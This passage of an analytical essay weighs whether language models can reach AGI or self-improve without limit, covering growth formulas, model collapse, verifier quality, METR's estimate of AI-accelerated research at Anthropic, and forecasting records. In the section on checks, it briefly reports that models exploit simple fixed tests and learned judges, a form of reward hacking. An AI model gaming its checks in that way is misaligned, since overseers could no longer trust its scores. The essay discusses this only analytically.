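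The model learns much more from its text than a child does, including dozens of languages and a good deal of law and chemistry. But children also learn from more than words. In talks, LeCun has estimated that a child's eyes send about two megabytes of data a second. By that estimate, a child has received roughly 10¹⁴ bytes by the age of four, more than the roughly 6 × 10¹³ bytes in the model's 15 trillion tokens of text. However, much of what children see is repetitive, and blind children learn to speak well, so vision can't fully explain why children need so few words.

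Evolution may explain some of the difference. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which would fit into less than a gigabyte at two bits each. A model with 8 billion weights usually takes up 16 gigabytes. The genome is therefore too small to contain much detailed knowledge, but it could specify a very good way to learn. If so, far more efficient learning is physically possible, which gives researchers reason to expect better training methods than today's.

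### Driving and physical work

When LeCun mocked Musk's claim of superintelligence, he pointed out that most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while companies have billions of hours of training data and still no "level-5" car, meaning one that can drive itself anywhere and in any conditions a person could. One of the replies NDTV collected was that the teenager has had 17 years of training.

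That is about 100,000 waking hours, during which the teenager has learned what pedestrians are, how objects move and what other people are likely to do. The 20 hours build on all that learning, so they are better compared with how quickly a trained model learns a new task. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than people to learn most of ARC Prize's games. But the teenager did very little driving in those 17 years, while driverless cars have needed a great deal of it, so LeCun's point about data still holds in a weaker form.

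Another reply said that superhuman driverless cars already carry customers. Waymo has driven members of the public with nobody at the wheel since 2020, but only in areas it has prepared for, so its service falls short of level 5. Level 5 is also a harder standard than the comparison with a 17-year-old suggests, since a teenager with 20 hours of practice might not drive safely through a strange city in a snowstorm. Driverless cars mostly run on specialised systems, so they are little evidence of what LLMs can learn.

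LeCun also complained that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do with no prior training. A similar reply applies, since the child has spent years moving around and handling objects. Transformer reports that Douglas expects robotics to start working much sooner than most people think, but that is a forecast, and LeCun was talking about today's robots.

### Does AGI need lasting learning or a body?

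Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, lasting learning matters only as far as economically valuable work requires it. A model with good notes may do well at work that divides into separate tasks, such as checking contracts, but a team manager relies on years of impressions that nobody wrote down. The definition also doesn't specify how much physical work a system must be able to do. If cooking, nursing and construction count in proportion to the number of people who do them, a system without a capable body would have trouble qualifying.

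ARC Prize's definition concerns how efficiently a system learns, and its games don't require a player to remember anything after a game ends. A system could therefore match people on the games and still be unable to build on the experience a month later. The test leaves open whether that should count as matching human learning, which is a limitation of the test more than a fact about the models.

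Hassabis's standard for general intelligence requires all the cognitive abilities that people have, and building up knowledge over a lifetime is clearly one of them. To meet it, a model needs lasting learning or a substitute that works equally well, and the substitutes available in 2026 don't yet work that well. It is less clear whether his standard requires a body. People who become paralysed keep their intelligence, though they first learned about the world by moving through it. A system that had only read about falling objects could pass his Einstein test if reading had taught it enough about how they fall.

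## Could a language model improve itself without limit?

A model with fixed weights can still help build its successor. If it finds a better way to train models, the next one benefits, even though the first has learned nothing. If this happens often enough, it might lead to a singularity. According to the recall argument, it could not. But even a model that reasons well might fail to cause one, because the outcome depends on how much each improvement helps with the next.

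### From better machines to an explosion

Good reasoned that a machine cleverer than any person would also be better at designing machines, so it could design still better ones. He concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, in a passage quoted by the Vanderbilt philosopher David Thorstad in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). That conclusion is too strong, because a machine that designs better than any person might still be unable to improve on itself. And even if every machine could design a better one, the gains might shrink. Suppose the first successor is 10% more capable than the original, the second is 5% more capable than the first, and each later gain is half the one before. No successor will ever be more than 22% more capable than the original.

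### When does improvement speed up?

Economists who study innovation use a formula that fills this gap:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · L^λ

Here A is the capability of AI software, L is the research effort that goes into it, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as A grows. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and if it is lower, the rate less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate one another's work.

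Once AI does the research itself, L rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of L and dividing by A gives the proportional growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = A^(λ−β)

This rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β. If the two are equal, capability doubles at regular intervals. If λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer than the last.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works through two cases in which the number of processors stays fixed. In both, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and its first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same processors can run two such researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, progress slows, because the number of researchers only doubles. If each takes one and a half times as many, progress accelerates, because the number of researchers grows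 faster than the number of papers needed.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Slowing case | Accelerating case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 papers, 6.8 months | 6.75 papers, 0.8 months |

Progress gets harder in both cases. In the formula, λ is 1 in both, while β is about 1.58 in the slowing case and 0.58 in the accelerating one. Mathematically, the accelerating case reaches infinite capability after eight months, but physical limits or something else the formula leaves out would prevent this.

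To compare the two forces in real fields, Forethought uses a single number, r, which is how many times software doubles each time the total research on it doubles. Under steady growth, r equals λ/β, so the dividing line is 1. It reports these central estimates from Epoch AI:

| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency with data | 1.6 |
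| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

If r is 1.4, each doubling would take about 82% as long as the one before. If r is 0.8, it would take 19% longer. Forethought concludes that r is probably above 1 for AI software, but the plausible range for computer vision alone is 0.8 to 2.4. The vision estimate uses the number of researchers as a proxy for research effort. It also concerns the cost of training a system, while the example depends on the cost of running one.

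A process that is slowing down can still be very fast at first. If r were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. During that year, people might find it hard to tell this slowing growth from the start of an explosion.

### What happens when a model learns from itself?

The formula takes for granted that more research brings more improvement. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, argues that an LLM that increasingly learns from its own output will deteriorate instead. He describes the data for each new model as a mixture:

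P′ₜ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ

P is the true distribution of data, such as everything people write. Qₜ is what the current model produces, and αₜ is the share of the training signal that comes from outside the model. Training fits the next model to a mixture of P and Qₜ. According to Zenil's theorems, the models degenerate in two ways if αₜ shrinks to zero.

Models trained repeatedly on their own output lose variety through chance, as happens when you sample from a bag of ten balls, each a different colour. You draw a ball, note its colour and put it back, ten times, then fill a new bag with ten balls that match your list. Each colour has a 35% chance of being left out of the new bag, so on average only six or seven survive. A colour that disappears can never return, and if you keep repeating the process, all ten balls will be the same colour in fewer than 20 rounds on average. Similarly, a phrase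 that makes up one in a thousand samples of text has a 37% chance of being absent from the next thousand, so rare material tends to disappear first.

The models also drift. If μₜ is the average of some property of the model's output and μ_P is the true average, then

μₜ₊₁ = (1 − αₜ)μₜ + αₜμ_P + ξₜ

where ξₜ is a random error from training on a limited sample. The outside signal pulls the average back towards the truth. Without it, the errors accumulate. If a typical error is 1 unit, the average will typically be about 10 units off after 100 rounds and 100 units off after 10,000. With α fixed at 10%, the typical distance never exceeds about 2.3 units.

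Ilia Shumailov and colleagues had already described this deterioration, called model collapse, in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. Models trained repeatedly on their own output lost the rare parts of the data and then degenerated. Zenil adds an argument that this must happen whenever the outside signal fades.

Other researchers replied that developers can prevent collapse by continuing to accumulate real data. Zenil accepts this, since α then stays above zero. Even keeping the old data can be enough. Suppose that instead of emptying the bag each round, you add the ten new balls to all the earlier ones. The original ten balls' share of the bag approaches zero, yet no colour ever disappears, and the colours' shares fluctuate for a while and then settle. A shrinking share of outside data is therefore not enough by itself to cause collapse. This doesn't contradict Zenil's theorems, because his mixture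 contains output from only the latest model, while the bag holds output from every round.

### Does autonomy cut a system off from the world?

The theorems depend above all on what counts as outside signal. Zenil includes any signal whose correctness doesn't depend on what the model currently produces, such as feedback from an environment, simulation results and "outputs validated by an external verifier". A program that passes its tests and a prediction that an experiment confirms therefore both count, and so does a proof that a model writes and Lean accepts, even if no person reads it. The theorems don't cover reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as Zenil acknowledges for systems with a lasting external check.

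He then tries to narrow the exception by arguing that improvement through a verifier requires a perfect one, which open-ended subjects lack. He says a learned judge will collapse along with the model, and a model will find ways to exploit a simple fixed test. He is right about exploitation, but his own mathematics does not show that the verifier must be perfect. In the drift equation, a noisy outside signal still pulls the model back as long as its errors average out. A biased signal is more dangerous because it steadily pulls the model towards the wrong goal. This is a serious failure, but it differs from collapse because the model becomes very good at the wrong task.

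Zenil also claims that autonomy forces α to zero. He says people who predict a singularity imagine systems that need less and less input from humans or their environment. They usually do imagine less human input, but Good's argument doesn't require a machine to stop observing the world, and a machine that designs better machines would have good reason to test them. A physicist who works alone still depends on measurements. Similarly, an AI system could run its own experiments and train its own successors without people, and its α would stay well above zero.

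Zenil also argues from information theory that processing data cannot add information about its source, so a model that trains only on its own output can't learn more about the world. This is true, but mathematical questions can often be answered without new information. For example, the axioms already determined whether every operator on a Hilbert space has an invariant subspace. Claude's counterexample added no information in this technical sense, but it answered a question that had been open for decades.

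Zenil's remedy is for AI to search for the shortest program that would generate the data. Given 2, 4, 6, 8, such a system finds the rule for even numbers and can produce the missing 10 and 12. He thinks current LLMs can't do this, because their training objective captures only correlations. The network that Nanda and colleagues decoded is a counterexample, at least at a small scale, because it found a rule that worked for sums it had not seen.

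### How good are the available checks?

If outside checks prevent collapse, their quality limits how far self-improvement can go. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked the checks from most to least reliable:

| Check | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | A proof checker | Applies to few subjects |
| Running the work | Tests, compilers, benchmarks | Wrong work can pass |
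| Learned judge | A model that grades answers | The trained model can exploit its mistakes |
| The model's own signals | Confidence, or agreement among its answers | Can reinforce confident errors |

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) found that 69% of 45 self-improving systems relied on a target that a machine could check, such as a test suite or an answer key. It also observes that self-improvement has been strongest where the checks are strongest, though it calls this a pattern and not a measured law. The pattern probably exists partly because researchers tend to work where checking is easy.

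In an experiment from the survey by Chen and colleagues, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. Without outside feedback, the amount of new content in each revision fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they had. Adding a single verification step in the third round led them to produce new content again. This suggests that a little outside feedback can help a lot, but nobody has established the minimum needed to sustain improvement indefinitely.

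Automated loops can also train models. A system called A-Evolve-Training ran all the training that follows pretraining for a 30-billion-weight model, working for several weeks without human involvement. It proposed changes to the data and methods, launched training runs and decided what to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry scored 0.87, and placed eighth out of about 4,000. Partway through, its internal score kept reaching new highs while its external score did not improve. The system detected this and started treating a high internal score as a reason to reject a change.

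That is an encouraging response to a biased check, though it worked only because the system had a second score to compare with the first. People had also chosen the goal and the range of changes the system could make.

### Why do people still choose the direction?

Chen and colleagues divide choosing a research direction into two tasks. The first is judging whether a proposed project is sound and worth the money. The second is coming up with the questions and noticing when a question that still scores well is no longer worth pursuing.

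Researchers can test models on the first task, although the standard is less firm than in mathematics. One benchmark in the survey takes 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference and compares models' verdicts with the reviewers' scores. All twelve models tested were too optimistic. Anthropic built a smaller test, TASTE, from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Human researchers agree with its answers only about 77% of the time, even though its designers looked for cases where people agree. A model trained on such judgments would get a much noisier signal than a proof checker provides.

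The second task is harder to train for because every check takes a question as given. A proof checker, for example, can confirm every step of a proof without showing whether the proof was needed. Chen and colleagues warn that an automated researcher could stay honest, varied and accurate while pursuing a goal that no longer mattered. They add that measurable goals may displace important ones, which also happens to human researchers. People have journals, funders and rivals to correct them, though that correction is slow and unreliable.

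### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Estimates of how much AI increases productivity vary widely with what people measure. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before they had coding agents. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that its Mythos Preview model made them four times as productive. METR (2026) got lower estimates when it asked people how AI had changed the value of their work: 1.3 times in March 2025, 2 times in March 2026, and a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

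The amount of code written is a poor measure of research because programming is only part of the work. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that if the other parts were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could increase the amount of code only up to a limit. Someone who had spent half their time coding could at most double their output, even if coding became instant. An eightfold rise in code therefore means that either the bottleneck is not strict or much of the extra code contributes little.

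The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which found that the company's pace had roughly doubled. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on its capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the results quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Overall, METR judges that the speed-up could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though it is very unsure of the figure. On that estimate, Anthropic would have worked at about 1.2 times its former pace without AI.

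The assessment has several weaknesses, most of which METR points out itself. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a post that Chan and Huamani reproduce. He said publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster, but accepted that the removal makes METR's work harder to check.

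People also still run the research. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that most of the acceleration comes from researchers who use AI as an assistant. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. In the growth formula, L is therefore still partly human and does not yet rise in proportion to A.

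In informal polls, employees who used Anthropic's newest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers these polls very weak evidence. Even if the estimates are right, the company as a whole could be only twice as productive. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast.

A singularity also requires the pace of progress to keep rising, whereas a very good tool could double it once and then have no further effect. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

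### Forecasts that move both ways

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario in April 2025 in which AI automates its own development in 2027. That December, the group delayed its forecasts by about three years and put superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. By the spring, its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). He defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it.

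The group shortened its forecasts sharply in November, mainly because of METR's estimate for Anthropic. The update's unanimous forecast is that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a large and deliberate slowdown. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance somewhat below 50% and thinks some people are overreacting, although he expects very rapid progress.

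It is good practice to change a forecast when the evidence changes, but these dates moved by years in both directions within twelve months, and the latest change relies heavily on one company's data over one year. If Anthropic's true speed-up is in the lower half of METR's range, the case for 2027 is much weaker.

### Improvement with losses

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models now help to improve themselves but doubts that this will lead to a sudden takeoff. He argues that a runaway loop must be closed, bring larger gains with each round, and not lose efficiency as it runs. He expects friction to break all three conditions.

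Some of the friction arises because agents can automate only some kinds of research. They are good at improving a single number, such as a model's loss on a test, while the best human researchers make many ideas work together. The last few per cent of performance are the hardest to gain without making the model worse at something else. Lambert recalls great excitement during his doctorate about software that would design neural networks automatically, but it never changed his job.

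Adding agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher can benefit from three or four at once, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day to give them. Lambert expects models to have the same problem when they direct other models, because copies of similar models tend to propose similar ideas. If he is right, λ in the growth formula is low. For example, if doubling the number of agents raised the rate of progress by only 20%, λ would be about 0.26, and growth would accelerate only if β were even smaller.

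Companies also have to decide who gets their processors. Lambert doubts that they will give unsupervised AI researchers billions of dollars' worth of computation.

METR's results support part of Lambert's account, because the gap between what employees report and what the company achieves is the kind of loss he describes. But he also expected progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential in hindsight, and a doubling of the pace in a year doesn't fit a straight line so far. A year is too short to settle the question, and nobody knows how a point on the index relates to A in the formula. Lambert thinks this friction would still allow AI to replace most remote workers, which he calls a common threshold for AGI, so in his view AGI could arrive without a singularity.

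### Thorstad's case for doubt

Thorstad argues that the singularity hypothesis needs extraordinary evidence because it predicts extraordinary growth. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. But growth that looks like this can level off. For example, a 1960 model of world population fitted the data available at the time and predicted an infinite population by 2026. The United Nations now expects the population to level off at about 11 billion.

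His most familiar reason for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find because the easiest ones are found first. In the United States, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to over 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Researchers kept doubling the capacity of computer chips every two years between 1971 and 2014, but by the end this took about 18 times as much effort.

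These examples show that β is above zero, which the accelerating case in Forethought's example already assumes, but they don't show that β is greater than λ. The chip figures suggest it is smaller. Over those 43 years, capacity doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, which gives an r of around 5. If better chips had automatically supplied more chip researchers, growth would have accelerated despite the falling productivity.

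A commenter on Riley Harris's summary of the paper says Thorstad never claimed diminishing returns were decisive. He lists them as one reason for doubt, then asks for a strong argument on the other side. That is a fair way to set the burden of proof, and nobody has fully met it because estimates for r vary so widely.

Another of his reasons weakens the case for an explosion more. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 to 114 billion, or about 33 million times, but computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent. On tasks such as chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential growth in hardware brought only steady gains in performance. If research ability also lags behind A, then L does not rise in proportion to A. If L grew only as the square root of A, for example, the condition for acceleration would be λ/2 > β, and Forethought's accelerating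 case, with λ at 1 and β at 0.58, would slow down instead.

### Processors and slow experiments

The formula also leaves out computation, which AI researchers need to test ideas. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to see whether extra research labour could make up for a shortage of processors. In one version of their analysis it could, so better AI researchers could keep speeding up progress on the same machines. In the other version, which accounted for how large the leading experiments had become, labour and processors were both essential.

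If the second version is right and the stock of processors is fixed, a million more AI researchers would mostly wait for processors. Useful research effort would stop growing, and the proportional growth rate would fall as A^(−β), however high λ was. Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computation each experiment needs, so the same processors can run more experiments. This has happened before, and it could happen again as long as small experiments remain a good guide to large models. Training runs add further delay. If each new generation took three months to train, there could be only four a year, unless researchers shortened the runs or found improvements that didn't require a new model.

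Companies are still buying processors, so assuming a fixed number of them is a deliberately severe test. Other fields have delays that more processors won't remove. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that optimists expect AI to automate software research first, where it can easily generate its own training data, and then learn other fields from a small amount of real-world data. Whether that is enough probably varies by field, because a clinical trial still takes far longer than a test of a new algorithm.

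## What observations would count for or against the claim?

It is easy to explain a result in a way that fits one's existing view. The explanation may be right, but it tells us little unless the person also says what result would have changed their mind. For example, a critic can say that a model that proved a theorem recombined known methods, and an optimist can say that somebody will soon fix a model's failure to learn anything from a month's work.

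### When is a result evidence?

An observation supports one view over another only if it was likelier under that view. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds after = odds before × P(result | view A) / P(result | view B)

Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* reports that an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems. Suppose that before the test, a believer in the recall argument gave such a high score a 10% chance, because unpublished problems can still resemble published ones, and an opponent gave it 80%. The score was eight times as likely under the opponent's view, so a reader who had thought the two views equally likely should now give the opponent's view an 89% chance of being right. If the solutions had been online for years, both sides would have expected a high score. If the believer had given it an 80% chance and the opponent 85%,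 the same reader would move only from 50% to 51.5%.

These probabilities are invented, and a believer in the recall argument who had given a high score a 40% chance would lose much less confidence after seeing one. But anyone who counts a high score against the recall argument must count a low one in its favour. In this example, a low score had a 90% chance under the recall argument and a 20% chance under its rival, so it would have raised the recall argument's probability from 50% to 82%.

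Benchmark failures can be as misleading as successes. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* describes an audit by researchers at Yale and elsewhere of 250 answers that physics benchmarks had marked wrong. Only 12 contained a physics error by the model. The auditors also found ambiguous definitions, incorrect reference answers and correct responses that graders had rejected. If the reference answer is wrong, even a model that reasons perfectly will be marked wrong, so that failure isn't evidence for either side.

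### Claims that survive every result

*El test de Einstein*, a 2026 column in El País, describes how chess stopped counting as a sign of intelligence when a machine beat the world champion, and how the same happened with Go, poker and the Turing test. If someone would call any success recall, then success is just as likely on their view as on the opposite one, so the likelihood ratio is always 1 and no result can count against their view. But their view also stops ruling anything out. If even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would count as recall, then recall might also be enough to run a company or design a drug, and "it only recalls" is no longer a reason to expect LLMs to fall short of AGI.

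The other side can likewise avoid being proved wrong by saying "the gap is temporary" without giving a date, or by postponing the date every year. Musk once gave a date, saying that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions* marks that forecast as mostly false.

Dropping a test can still be reasonable. Chess programs won by searching enormous numbers of positions, which showed that chess needs less general intelligence than people had thought. Anyone who drops a test should say what they got wrong and name the next test before seeing its results. Chollet did roughly this when he credited o3 with an ability that earlier GPT models lacked and then published harder tests.

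Physicists also distinguish between explaining a known result and predicting a new one. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) recounts that general relativity accounted for a drift in Mercury's orbit of 43 arcseconds per century, which astronomers had known about for decades. This was impressive because Einstein had not adjusted the theory to fit the number. The theory also predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by twice the Newtonian amount, which was stronger evidence because nobody had yet measured it. People explained this year's proofs as recombined human work after the proofs appeared, and that explanation would fit almost any other proof equally well.

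### What did the AAAI survey ask?

People often cite a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) as evidence against LLMs reaching AGI. In it, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The Decoder reported this as a finding about language models, under the headline *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

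The question was about scaling all current approaches, not just language models. A respondent who expected LLMs to reach AGI after some new kind of training could have agreed with the majority. The question also didn't cover whether models only recall or whether a singularity was possible. It set no deadline, so the majority can be shown wrong only if somebody reaches AGI by scaling, and people would then argue about which approaches were "current" in 2025.

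About two-thirds of the 475 respondents were academics and a fifth were students. They could choose which topics to answer questions on. For example, only 31% answered those on AI with a physical body, and according to the report this group was self-selected. The 76% may therefore be a share of far fewer than 475 people.

Expert opinion is worth more when the experts have a good record. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, was about 2054. OpenAI's agents solved one of them, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. That error of about 28 years is a reason to be cautious about what most researchers expect, though they may still be right about AGI.

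### Scoring 18 months of forecasts

The survey of mathematics forecasts appears in a review by the writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which also scores his own predictions:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
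| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Large effects on growth and employment | Most forecasters: none yet | None by October 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters about both benchmarks but still underestimated progress. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, made the largest errors. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

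This record counts against the recall argument only when a low forecast was based on that argument. Todd doesn't accept it, and his early forecasts were too low largely because he chose numbers between an older, slower trend and a faster one that had begun in 2024. The outcomes count more against critics who had said that models were close to their limit.

Optimists have a worse record in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks twelve of the most prominent public predictions. Five had come due by mid-August. The forecast of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was right, and the other four were too optimistic, including one that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. The two records are compatible, because predictions that attract attention tend to be bolder than the average of a panel.

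Forecasts with probabilities can be scored more precisely. The Brier score, a common method, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of the Millennium kind by the end of 2027, which scores 0.86 because it happened. Aidan McLau had given a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, which scores 0.36 because none did. Both scored worse than a 50% forecast would have. A single score means little, but forecasters are unlikely to do well by luck over dozens of forecasts.

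Long-range forecasts are harder to score. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra. The report's assumptions about growing computation have held up well, but its central date for AGI, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. AGI has not arrived by most people's standards, so that verdict compares an old forecast with newer ones, which could also be wrong.

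### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

On 30 December 2024, Marcus agreed on a bet about ten tasks with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The systems may be somewhat tailored to the tasks, but there can't be a separate one for each, and each task should take no more than about a million dollars of computation and ten person-weeks of effort. A panel of judges will decide the result.

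Four tasks are ones an ordinary adult might manage:

- Follow a new film and answer questions about it.
- Do the same for a new novel.
- Write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
- Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours.

Two of the tasks, writing sound legal briefs and producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, are at the level of a professional. The remaining four are at the limits of human ability: writing Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and translating published proofs into a form a computer can check.

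Brundage stands to lose $20,000 and Marcus $2,000, so the bet makes financial sense for Brundage only if he is at least 91% confident of winning. Early forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance of winning. In August 2026, Marcus counted "no more than two" tasks that AI could do. That fits his forecast that no single system would manage more than four by the end of 2025, although he was judging his own prediction.

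He made his count before the autumn's results. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC Prize's games are relevant to the video-game task, but those games are small grids and the bet covers almost any game. Claude's proofs are relevant to the tasks on discovery and checkable mathematics. However, Alpöge guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis, and the bet's translation task requires translating 20 out of 20 papers by other people, from different areas. Claude found the operator without invariant subspaces with much less help, but the judges would have to decide whether that result was "paradigm-shifting".

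The bet is better at detecting AGI than at detecting its absence. Because only six tasks fall below the top level, Brundage needs at least two of the hardest four to win. A system that did everything except the prize-winning books, screenplays and discoveries would score seven and lose, though most people can't do those things either. A win for Brundage would be strong evidence against the recall argument, while a narrow loss would be only weak evidence for it.

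Pairing an easier target with a harder one can make a near miss more informative. *Hurtling through 2026* checks such pairs in mid-year. For computer games made from a one-paragraph prompt, AI had probably met the easier target early but had clearly not yet met the harder one. An original text adventure with at least ten hours of play, as good as an admired human example, would meet the harder target. Two AI models helped reach these verdicts, so the author's own judgement of the games would be a useful check.

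### Could a model from 1911 find general relativity?

The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes Hassabis as saying of his Einstein test, "If that is possible, that would be AGI." NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports Musk's objection that the test describes superintelligence. The objection matters mainly if a system fails, because nearly everyone alive in 1911 would have failed too. Suppose a generally intelligent system had a 5% chance of passing and a system that only recalled had a 0.1% chance. A pass would multiply the odds of general intelligence by 50, but a failure would multiply the odds of recall by only 1.05.

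Hiding the names of theories may not stop a modern model from recognising them. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a 20-billion-weight model could tell which of two theories had reinterpreted the same evidence in a new way, using three historical episodes and two invented ones. The model was right 87% of the time when the theories had their usual names and 48% when they were disguised, where guessing gives 50%. The recall argument predicts this drop, at least for a small model from 2025. But the model still scored 100% on the disguised version of Einstein's special relativity, because it could recognise the formula (1 − v²)^(−1/2) even with different letters.

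Researchers have therefore begun to train models on old text alone. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights trained on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. It correctly answered 43% of a set of easy school science questions, while a modern model with about half as many weights correctly answered 77%. A model that struggles with school science would fail the Einstein test even if LLMs can make discoveries.

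Its training text is less than 0.4% the size of the 15 trillion tokens in the earlier example of a modern model, and scientific papers from the Royal Society make up only 0.13% of its training text. Einstein published in German, and much of the mathematics he needed was in German, French and Italian, so a serious attempt would need to include all of that work.

Later knowledge also leaks into models trained on old text. Scanned books contain notes added by modern libraries, and developers often use a modern model to teach an old-text model to answer questions. Luo and colleagues mention a 13-billion-weight model with a 1930 cutoff that could name the American president of 1936. To limit such leaks, they restricted TypewriterLM's practice answers to words from the historical source and a short list of common function words.

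They also checked the cutoff by measuring the probability the model assigned to descriptions of events from different years. The probability fell for events after 1913, while a modern model's stayed fairly flat. This drop doesn't prove that the cutoff held. In *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff, models trained on old Chinese text assigned lower probability to descriptions of later years even when their training data included the history used for the test.

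A partial version of the test could be more useful than a pass or fail. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, which Hassabis leads, argues that LLMs can find patterns and make deductions but can't invent new explanations. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he thinks a model could probably derive general relativity if given Einstein's starting assumptions. In 1911, little of the available data required a new theory. Astronomers had attributed the drift in Mercury's orbit to an unseen planet, Vulcan, and Zahavy expects an AI to do the same.

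Researchers could test this by giving different amounts of help to copies of one strong model trained only on text from before a certain date. One copy would get no help, another would get the thought that a falling person doesn't feel their own weight, and a third would get all of Einstein's assumptions. Zahavy predicts that only the third would succeed. The recall argument would gain the most support if all three failed.

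### Worlds with secret laws

Tests that use invented physics don't need old text. In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built 22 simulated worlds whose laws differ from ours and kept half of the worlds private. Over several rounds, a model places particles, receives noisy measurements of their motion, and revises its hypotheses. To pass, it must both predict new motions accurately and explain the law.

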